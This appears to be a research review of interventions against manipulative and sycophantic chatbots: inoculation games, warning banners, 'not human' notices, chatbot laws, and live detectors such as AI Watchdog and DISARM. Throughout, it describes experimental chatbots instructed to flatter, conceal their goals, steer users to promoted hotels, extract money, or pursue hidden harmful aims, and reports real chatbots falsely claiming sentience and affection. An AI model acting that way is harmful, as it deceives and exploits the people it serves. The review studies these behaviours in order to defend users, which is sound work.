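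The most relevant comparison for emotional manipulation is between the factual and emotional versions of the housing chatbot. Orchinik and Rand chart both results but give no separate figure for the emotional version in the text. They report that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across 32 estimates, which cover every combination of warning with topic or style of argument. But 30 of those estimates come from the second experiment, which did not vary the style, so the test is a poor guide to whether the warning worked as well against emotional arguments as against factual ones. An emotional argument for denser housing is also very different from a companion chatbot begging its user to stay.

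The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100 compared with the control group, and the plausible range extends only to a fall of 2.35 points. This is encouraging, but people could still trust generative AI in general while dismissing a sound argument from the chatbot they are talking to. The experiments had no balanced chatbot to test for this, and Orchinik and Rand recommend studying how the warnings affect beneficial persuasion.

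Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They rated the same opinions before and after the conversation, and could infer from a warning about manipulation that they should not change their minds. In the first experiment, they also chose which of two organizations should receive a $100 donation. This gave them a reason to answer sincerely, but the main result averages that choice with four opinion questions. The specific warning made the purpose of the conversation obvious yet hardly worked better than the general one, which counts slightly against this explanation.

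### Playing the part of a language model

A more ambitious approach teaches people how a chatbot learns to persuade. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They first choose the most likely next word in a sentence, then copy the pattern of example answers, and finally pick whichever of two answers a scoring system prefers. A running score shows how well they are learning.

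Some exercises show how things go wrong. One example answer calls New York a former capital of the United States, so when the next question asks for the capital, the "correct" answer is New York. Other exercises include manipulative dialogue from a film, a persuasive message about losing weight, and answers that use emotional appeals and personal details.

Players of LLMimic, like players of *Bad News*, produce the kind of content they should later resist. But *Bad News* teaches people to recognize manipulative messages, while LLMimic mostly teaches them about the system that writes the messages. LLMimic also doesn't give players rebuttals to practise, so it only partly counts as inoculation.

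Fan and colleagues tested the training on 274 American adults, about half of whom watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI instead of being trained. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second had instructions to manipulate people into giving money for no particular cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York but steered them towards promoted ones, even when these were over budget. The money was imaginary in all three cases.

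| What the chatbot wanted | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
| Money for no particular cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| A booking at a promoted hotel | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| All three combined | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) |

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The share of people persuaded fell by less, about a fifth (11 percentage points), because odds are not the same as probability. Even this smaller effect is uncertain, since it is only just statistically significant after adjusting for things like education and experience with AI, and a simple comparison of the two totals falls just short of significance.

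None of the three scenarios shows a clear effect on its own. For the manipulative chatbot, 11 people paid in each group, and the percentages differ only because one group had 34 people and the other had 42. Distinguishing a gap of six percentage points from chance would usually take more than 800 people in each group.

Among those who gave money, people who had used LLMimic gave more to the charity than the control group (an average of $72, compared with $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43, compared with $61). Fan and colleagues see this as a sign that people were telling good requests from bad ones, but the evidence is weak because the amounts for the manipulative chatbot come from only 22 people. LLMimic also reduced the share of people who gave to charity by about as much as it reduced the share who paid the manipulative chatbot. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may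 build general resistance to persuasion, including legitimate persuasion.

The instructions for the money-solicitation scenario told everyone that the chatbot might try to get money out of them, and that they should be cautious and not give it away easily. Both groups were therefore forewarned, which may have left less for the tutorial to add. Some people paid anyway. One person who had completed LLMimic explained, "The model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out."

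It is also unclear why the tutorial would have worked. People who used LLMimic rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but those with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups and didn't predict who was persuaded either. The groups barely differed on the two most relevant literacy questions, whether people notice AI influencing their decisions and whether they can prevent it.

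Perhaps the tutorial made people more careful without making them feel more knowledgeable. In the hotel scenario, tutorial users spent 9.5 minutes with the chatbot, versus 7.0 in the control group. They also felt better informed and rated the chatbot as more persuasive, although fewer of them chose a hotel it promoted. Some of the overall difference may instead have been due to chance.

LLMimic has little to do with attachment. The researchers classified only 5% to 8% of the chatbots' sentences as using an emotional strategy, and another 4% to 9% as building a relationship. The conversations averaged about eight minutes.

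### Training against wrong answers and flattery

Chatbots can also mislead people without using persuasion, by giving a confident wrong answer. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether reading about ChatGPT's limits would make people rely less on its wrong answers. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and four of those answers were wrong.

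Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clear effect was that they rejected more of the correct answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1% in the control group.

Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because such an aversion should also have made students reject more of the wrong answers. But the students did reject slightly more of them, and a sample of 36 is too small to rule the explanation out or to show that the text had no useful effect on over-reliance. Two other studies had better results. In an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, which Puppart and Aru cite, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. More recently, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reported that AI literacy training improved how students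 managed their use of a language model in a science task.

A strength of the Estonian study is that participants had little chance to guess its purpose, because the researchers presented it as a study of motivation in mathematics. It is limited as evidence about manipulation because the students never talked to ChatGPT and only looked at a finished answer and decided whether to use it.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) used real conversations to test training about sycophancy. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

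Everyone watched a short video that introduced AI literacy and warned that language models tend to agree with their users. The control group then watched a second video with five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about how a chatbot's agreement can reinforce a user's bias, and five ways to discourage that agreement, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

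The training did not make people's final rankings more accurate. It also did not stop GPT-4o from repeating wrong items from users' first rankings, and the more of these it repeated, the worse people's final rankings were. The one clear improvement was that GPT-4o became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, with odds about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. In the trained group, agreement between user and chatbot on the order of the wrong items also fell, but it had started much higher than in the other group, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

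The control group had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tests only whether detailed advice adds anything to a basic warning. With 60 people, it could have missed a modest benefit.

The training also differed from inoculation in that it mainly tried to make people write prompts that produce less flattery, rather than make them resist it. This approach works only if the user wants criticism, but it could help someone who wants an honest opinion about an argument with their sister. They could describe the argument without revealing which sibling they are, or ask the chatbot to make the other side's case.

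### A chatbot that does the inoculating

A chatbot can also act as the trainer. In Szabó, Yang and colleagues' *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (2026), a chatbot called Forty took the wrong side of a health or environmental question and guided people to refute it. If someone simply disagreed, Forty asked them to find evidence and explain why. It usually refused to supply the evidence itself, on the grounds that searching for it would strengthen the person's defences.

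This study is closer to McGuire's method than the other chatbot studies are. It trains people to defend a particular belief, such as that regular brushing is good for teeth, by having them practise answering objections. They then read a full-strength misleading essay that attacks the belief and rate how certain they are of the belief on McGuire's 15-point scale. Each of the 61 people in the analysis completed four lessons on different topics. They talked to Forty in one, read a supportive essay in another, wrote their own refutations in a third and had no training in the fourth.

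After the misleading essay, certainty fell by 2.18 points with no training, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after talking to Forty. The chatbot's large apparent advantage depends on the analysis. In a direct comparison, Forty clearly beat no training but did not clearly beat reading or writing. It beat both when Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's certainty had fallen without training. In a model that accounted for differences between both people and topics, none of the three methods was clearly better than no training, and Forty's estimated benefit was 0.32 points.

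Practice can also be unsettling. One participant wrote afterwards that they "did lose a little confidence in my belief." Another replied, "No, i'd like to talk to you more," when Forty tried to end the conversation. Forty kept going and taught them how to find reliable information about visits to the dentist. This was harmless, but a chatbot that trains people to leave an AI companion would need to handle such a request differently.

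The study shows that a chatbot can run an inoculation exercise and adapt it to what each person already knows. It doesn't show whether the exercise protects people against another chatbot, because the attack it used was an essay. For emotional manipulation, a trainer like Forty could play a needy companion, respond to the user's attempts to leave and explain its tactics afterwards. This would be much closer to a real manipulative conversation than a video is, though the user would have no existing relationship with the trainer.

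People might come to rely on the trainer. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged misinformation much better while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without its help declined over four weeks. The same may not happen with Forty, because that AI gave people corrections, whereas Forty made them do most of the work themselves. A study of Forty would need to test people without its help some weeks later.

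Komissarov's February 2026 proposal for AI courses also relies on practice. He expects students to move from enthusiasm about AI to disillusionment when it fails them, and then to more selective trust. In one of his examples, an AI praised a student's statistical analysis but missed a basic error that a classmate spotted at once. The student then began routinely asking the AI what was wrong with a piece of work before asking whether it was any good. Komissarov also suggests a game in which learners build a flattering AI.

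This remains a proposal. His evidence consists of informal observations from a course with 57 students and no control group, and he acknowledges that he may have noticed mainly what fitted his theory. He says a proper test would randomly assign people to inoculation, ordinary instruction or nothing, and measure whether they trust and doubt AI when they should. It would also follow up on their real decisions after a delay, and check whether the training protects against kinds of distortion it didn't cover. None of the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, Fan, Puppart and Aru, Koyuturk or Szabó and their colleagues does all of this.

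### Does practice add anything to a warning?

Warnings, the simplest treatment, have produced the strongest result so far, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that warnings work better than practice. Orchinik and Rand had nearly 12 times as many participants as Fan and colleagues and more than 50 times as many as Koyuturk and colleagues, so they could detect much smaller effects. They also measured small changes in opinion, while LLMimic had to change a yes-or-no decision to show an effect.

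The parts of inoculation that go beyond a warning, such as practice, may not be worth the time in a course for chatbot users. Testing this directly would require one group that reads a warning and another that reads the same warning and then practises. Lain and colleagues made a similar comparison in phishing research and found that training pages did no better than emails warning of consequences. The same could be true of chatbots, at least in the first few minutes after the lesson.

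Practice may matter more as time passes. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, people read the warning just before the conversation. In the misinformation research, lessons that people did not use immediately could fade within days. Applying the warning during the conversation might have strengthened the lesson, but the researchers did not have people return for a second conversation. A company could show the warning before every conversation, though people may stop reading it if they see it that often.

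Warnings may also work better on arguments than on pleas. Someone who reads that a chatbot can be one-sided has a reason to discount its argument for a higher minimum wage, but a companion that implies it will be lonely offers little argument to discount. A warning might still help against a curiosity hook like Jessie's, but it is unknown whether one would help someone who has talked to the same companion for six months.

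Flattery is a harder test of the same warning because a sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what people already thought, so those people had a position to defend.

Finally, the persuasive chatbots in these experiments had one goal and pursued it throughout a short conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say it is unclear whether prebunking carries over to conversations that mix manipulative messages with helpful ones, so they treat the timing of a warning as something to test. A user who reads a warning, has 20 pleasant exchanges and then says goodnight may no longer be thinking about manipulation when the chatbot responds with a guilt trip.

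## Does knowing that a chatbot flatters, or is not human, protect its users?

Telling people that a chatbot flatters makes them trust it slightly less, but does little or nothing to stop the flattery from convincing them they were in the right. Telling them that it isn't human seems to do even less, mostly because they already know. Several laws nevertheless require notices that a chatbot isn't human, and legislators are considering warnings about flattery too.

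### Three labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. All of them had been in certain kinds of dispute, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each conversation lasted eight rounds.

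The groups differed only in the banner displayed above the chat throughout. One group had no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, try to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how each group differed from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. Moral trust means, roughly, how honest and well-meaning the chatbot seemed.

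| Banner | Moral trust | Perceived objectivity | Belief that they were in the right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair the conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warning about flattery | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warning about flattery and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

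Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. That is roughly right, but the two effects were similar in size. The warnings lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which probably isn't chance, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which could be chance.

The researchers had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. Of the four tests of the flattery warnings, only the test of the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict met that standard. The other three did not rule out a small benefit.

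The warning banners also barely changed what people thought of the chatbot. A difference of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen person who saw a warning would find the chatbot less objective than a randomly chosen person who saw none about 53 times in 100. So the experiment tests the effect of telling people about flattery, not the effect of their believing that it is happening to them. Many participants may have read the warning and decided that their own chatbot was being fair.

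Every chatbot in the experiment flattered, and the researchers did not ask people how right they felt before the conversation. The experiment therefore can't show how much the flattery influenced people, or how much of that influence a warning could have removed. The warnings did make people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again (by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations). If people act on that reluctance, they could hear less flattery in the long run.

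*Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as showing that warning labels do not reduce a sycophantic AI's ability to make people overconfident in political discussions. Despite the title, a warning label alone is closer to forewarning than to inoculation, so this result provides little evidence about whether practice in resisting flattery would work.

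### Why a warning about flattery might not help

People can see through flattery and still respond to it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) showed this in 2010 with department-store advertising that praised readers' sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognized the praise as a way to sell clothes. But their immediate reactions (implicit attitudes) were more favorable than their considered opinions, and better predicted whether they expected to shop there. In one of the studies, according to HKUST, the researchers asked 55 students about the store again three days later.

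The parallel with chatbots is imperfect, because the advertising made people like a store, while a sycophantic chatbot changes what people think about their own behaviour. Chan and Sengupta also found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who had just written about something they would like to change in themselves than on people who had written about a trait they valued. This finding may be more relevant, because someone who opens a chatbot after a row with their sister, wondering whether it was their fault, is probably more like the people who had just criticized themselves.

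Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for. The warnings left these feelings unchanged, with differences of at most 0.07 standard deviations, so the flattery could keep working. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit any other in which flattery works through something the warnings didn't change.

Experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* are also weak evidence against this explanation. According to The Decoder, whether the chatbot sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgement of their own fault. The tone did affect moral trust, so there too trust changed while influence did not. The evidence is weak because a chatbot can validate someone even in a flat tone.

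The other finding comes from experiments by Rathje and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversations mainly because the chatbots validated them. If the same is true of conversations about personal conflicts, users may discount a chatbot's compliments but still accept its reasons. Those reasons are hard to check because the chatbot has heard only the user's side.

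People may also accept a warning but assume it applies to other people, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Rathje's results make it plausible, because participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who are watching for flattery may miss it in a chatbot that seems fair.

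Research on advertising suggests a way around this. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to spot advertisements that relied on bogus authorities. The researchers told some students that they were vulnerable to such advertisements. They asked others how convincing they found an example, then pointed out that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. Students who were shown that they had been fooled became more resistant than those who were only told they were vulnerable.

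Ibrahim's warnings addressed the user as "you", but they stated the risk without demonstrating it. An easy demonstration would be to have users describe a quarrel from their own point of view, then describe it from the other person's in a new chat, and see whether the chatbot sided with each person in turn. This would be much closer to inoculation than a banner is, because users would experience a little of the flattery and learn how to expose it. It is unclear whether it would make them more willing to apologise.

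There is little evidence for a further explanation, that a warning gives people false confidence in their understanding of the chatbot, which may lead them to rely on it more. If this were the main effect, people who saw the warnings should have felt more in the right than people who saw no banner, but the estimates lean slightly the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two studies for this idea, but in one of them, by Puppart and Aru, students who had read about ChatGPT's mistakes did not rely on it more. False confidence could still cancel out some of a warning's benefit if it makes some people complacent while others become more careful.

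Another, simpler problem may be that a general warning doesn't tell the user which replies to doubt. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines this by simulating users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. Some of them suspect that the chatbot is sycophantic but don't know to what degree. These informed users became convinced of false beliefs much less often than users who suspected nothing. But when the chatbot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, they were still misled more often than with a chatbot that was never sycophantic. When the sycophancy was very heavy, it was easy to detect, and informed users quickly grew sceptical.

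Knowing about sycophancy therefore protects ideal reasoners a lot, though not completely. It helped Ibrahim's participants little, if at all. This suggests that people are vulnerable both because they lack information and because they fail to use what they have.

### Why warnings did better against political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand estimated that a short warning roughly halved a political chatbot's influence. An experiment in Britain had a similar result and helps narrow down why the warning worked.

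Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

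Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 among people who had read the instructions. People noticed the label, and 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Of those shown no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

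No experiment seems to have tested the same warning against both political persuasion and flattery, so any explanation of the different results is inference. One explanation is that people warned about political persuasion feel free to keep the opinion they started with, while people warned about flattery have to give up a comfortable one to heed the warning. In the political experiment, people who had read the instructions silently argued back more. Few people want to argue back against flattery, because they would have to make the case against themselves.

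This can't be the whole explanation. If warnings only helped people defend a position against an opponent, people who already agreed with the chatbot should have benefited less. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the effect of reading the instructions depended on whether people already supported the policy.

Another possibility is that people resist when they learn that someone is trying to change their minds. The campaign was doing this and had told its chatbot to hide it. Sycophancy is often a by-product of training, so a warning about it describes a tendency rather than someone's plan to influence the user. People may not need to feel resentment to resist, though, since reading the chatbot's instructions did not clearly make them angrier.

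The subject of the conversation seems a less likely explanation, because Marvel and Ju's study was also about politics, and warnings did not prevent overconfidence there when the AI was sycophantic. It seems to matter more whether the chatbot is trying to change the user's mind or agreeing with the user. Orchinik and Rand also caution that their warnings may work differently outside political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as the minimum wage, so their results may not apply to personal subjects such as a family quarrel.

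Some of the difference may come from measurement, because the political experiments recorded opinions before and after the conversation, which makes small effects easier to detect. But reading the chatbot's instructions had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and Ibrahim's intervals rule out a benefit that large. Although the outcomes are too different to compare exactly, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

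### Reminders that a companion is not human

Many of the new chatbot laws rely on the kind of notice that had no effect in these experiments. Under New York law, a companion app must remind its users, at intervals of three hours or less, that it isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, requires operators to tell minors that the chatbot is not human and to remind them every three hours to take a break. It requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

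Other states have followed. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Several modelled their proposals on SB 243, and regular notices that the chatbot isn't human are among the most common provisions. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by then, but the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, which would require such notices and break reminders for minors after three hours.

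In the European Union, a duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point out in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that it doesn't apply where this is already obvious. The duty may therefore not cover many AI companions, which they think pose the greatest emotional risks.

Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding users a chatbot is not human may not work and could do harm. People in relationships with chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so they expect it not to judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent.

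The two researchers are most worried about people who are already isolated. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns that reminding such a person that their one source of support isn't human may make them feel even more alone. In the most extreme cases, the researchers fear that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because someone may wish to join the companion in its own reality. They point to a young person who died by suicide and expressed this wish in a final message.

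The first half of this argument is better supported than the second. The "not human" banner had no detectable effect on any of Ibrahim's measures, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the AI label did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt towards their chatbot. Neither experiment found that a notice did harm, but neither involved users attached to the chatbot. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper is an opinion piece, and nobody can tell from one person's last message whether a reminder made any difference. The claim that reminders increase attachment combines separate findings about confiding and closeness, without an experiment that tests the whole sequence.

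Reminders may still be worth keeping. Adults in a short experiment know that they are talking to a machine, but a child or someone losing touch with reality may not. JCOTS describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use of chatbots. The chatbots' messages included false statements that they were sentient and returned the user's affection, which a notice could at least contradict. People also have a reasonable claim to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their behaviour.

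New York's wording may be more useful than simply telling users that a companion is AI. A user can know that a companion is software and still half believe that it misses them. Frei and Sparzynski point to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people attribute feelings to a program even though they know it is one. They favour notices explaining that the system imitates conversation and doesn't feel love or have preferences. Such a notice resembles part of the rebuttal to a guilt trip, since a companion without feelings can't be hurt when the user goes to bed. But it, too, might distress somebody who depends on the companion.

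It is also hard to decide when reminders should appear. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting them to emotional or intimate conversations, so that they don't interrupt other ones. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt users in those same conversations. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and want research on when to send them and when to pause them. A fixed interval avoids that choice but misses a lot of use, since someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night would never reach the three-hour mark.

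Unlike a notice that the companion isn't human, a break reminder prompts the user to stop and decide whether to continue, and it needn't comment on the relationship. These experiments tested only notices about what the chatbot is or does, so their results are no reason to drop break reminders.

### Should users or makers be responsible?

Warnings do little against flattery, and Ibrahim and colleagues worry that they also create a false sense of protection. The obvious alternative is to make chatbots flatter less. The researchers suggest that models could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a conflict before taking a side.

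The size of the effects supports the case for changing the model. In Cheng's earlier experiment, users' ratings of being in the right differed by about one point on a seven-point scale between a flattering chatbot and a critical one, and no warning had nearly as large an effect. This comparison overstates the case, because few companies would want to sell a chatbot that criticizes its users. But it shows that a chatbot's behaviour can affect users far more than a warning banner above it.

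JCOTS also puts most of the responsibility on makers. Drawing on the history of social media, it judges that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. It recommends default models with limited sycophancy and a ban on designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying. It would also require break reminders every two hours for all users and a summary of use at the end of each session. Frei and Sparzynski also suggest a duty of loyalty, which would legally oblige AI companion companies to prevent harmful dependence.

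Some users know that chatbots flatter them and like it, which is one reason to leave more to users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 10% of them, users expressed positive feelings about its sycophancy or related behaviour, and in about 9.5% they expressed serious concerns. Adults who find a supportive chatbot comforting may reasonably object if a legislature requires it to be sterner with them. However, people who post about sycophancy are unlikely to be typical users, and one poster recognized the flattery only after it had convinced them that their project would succeed.

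A rule against sycophancy is also hard to write. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a conflict, supporting their political views and failing to question how they frame a problem. A regulator would have to decide which of these count and how much agreement is too much. In the United States, courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech and whether users have a right to receive them.

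Heavy-handed rules could sacrifice real benefits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices converge on average and made them more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence. These results suggest that flattery does not always outweigh good advice, though the paper allows that the balance may be different in politics and in conflicts between groups. It also finds little evidence that market forces or users' choices push towards more harmful sycophancy, but Cheng's participants did prefer the chatbot that flattered them.

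The evidence favours putting more of the responsibility for flattery on makers. They can reduce it for everyone at once, while a user has to notice something pleasant, distrust it and work out what a franker answer would have been. Users still need some control, because no single amount of encouragement suits every person and purpose. JCOTS's proposal would give them some by letting them turn on features that are off by default.

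Some remedies for sycophancy are available to both users and developers. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues study how the framing of a user's message influences sycophancy, and they advise asking questions rather than making statements. Someone could ask "Was I unfair to my sister?" instead of saying that she had overreacted. A developer could also have the model turn such statements into questions before it answers, which would help people who have never heard of sycophancy.

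Disclosure can put pressure on companies even when it doesn't protect users directly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants supported stronger penalties for the campaign after reading what it had told its chatbot to do. The plain AI label had no such effect. Requiring companies to publish their instructions to companion chatbots might therefore discourage the worst instructions, if someone could check that the published versions were real. It would do less about flattery that comes from training, because there may be no instruction to publish.

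## Do warnings during the conversation protect people?

A live warning appears during a conversation when a detector flags the chatbot's latest message as manipulative. Unlike training, it doesn't depend on the user remembering a lesson. In three experiments from 2026, live warnings cut a chatbot's influence by roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters. The largest reduction came from a tool with access to the chatbot's plans, which an ordinary user would not have.

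### A watchdog beside the chat

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared live warnings with advance training in one experiment. Their tool, AI Watchdog, is an animated dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate AI model classifies a message as manipulative. The dog then names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the message.

The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation on social media. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 messages. Each time, it flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed human experiences, introduced a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful. After each of these messages, the user decided whether to go along with it.

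| Group | Steered choices people went along with | Manipulative messages people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Same briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly reduced compliance compared with no help. It lowered compliance by 18 percentage points, or about two of the ten choices. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help picked that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

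Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the written reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. But the people who had to write replies went along with the chatbot more often than those who could dismiss the warnings, though the difference could be due to chance. The reported error rates imply that each person got about 13 warnings, so people in the written-reply group had to stop and write after nearly half of the chatbot's messages. They may have got tired of it.

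The experiment does not show that live warnings work better than advance training. The dismissable warning clearly beat no help and the briefings fell just short of doing so, but the warning beat the briefings by only about six points. With 30 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of the basic briefing to 17 points in favour of the warning. Reliably detecting a true difference of six points would take more than 150 people per group.

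People also read the briefings just before the chat, when training should work best. A month later, the effect of the briefing might have faded, but the dog would still bark at the right moment. On the other hand, nobody had to pay for the hotel, and people may be more careful with their own money even without help.

Other research suggests that tying a warning to a particular moment helps. In the simulated scam calls in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people who got a single warning did no better than people who got none, while alerts at each stage of the call kept people suspicious for longer. These participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an upfront warning and fixed "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on how often shoppers chose the books that a chatbot promoted.

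### Noticing and resisting

The dismissable warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Across the five groups, 80% of people flagged no manipulative messages. People with dismissable warnings may have seen no point in flagging a message the dog had already warned them about. But when asked afterwards how present manipulation had been, they gave an average rating of 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for people without help. Perhaps they treated the dog's questions as a prompt to think about the choice rather than as evidence that the chatbot was manipulating them.

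In the experiment described earlier, people rarely flagged flattery or claims of human experience and usually went along with both. This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it. People flagged only 14% of the claims of human experience, and 27% of those claims failed to persuade, so people may have resisted every claim they flagged. Going along with a message also doesn't mean that the tactic worked. The flattering messages followed a compliment with a suggestion, and people may have accepted the suggestion because it was good. Similarly, someone can know that a chatbot has never smelled fresh bread and still want to visit the bakery it recommends. The experiment would have needed a group that got the same suggestions without the compliments to measure how much the flattery mattered.

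When the chatbot favoured one brand, people chose between two named options and went along with the chatbot only 29% of the time. This may be because steering is easier to resist when people have an alternative to compare.

### Warnings from the chatbot's own plan

The largest effect of live warnings so far comes from DISARM, an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. All participants talked to the same chatbot, but only 238 had DISARM.

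After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). A short tutorial followed. From then on, DISARM added a small tag under each manipulative reply. People could click on the reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and see the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of all the tactics so far, styled like a nutrition label.

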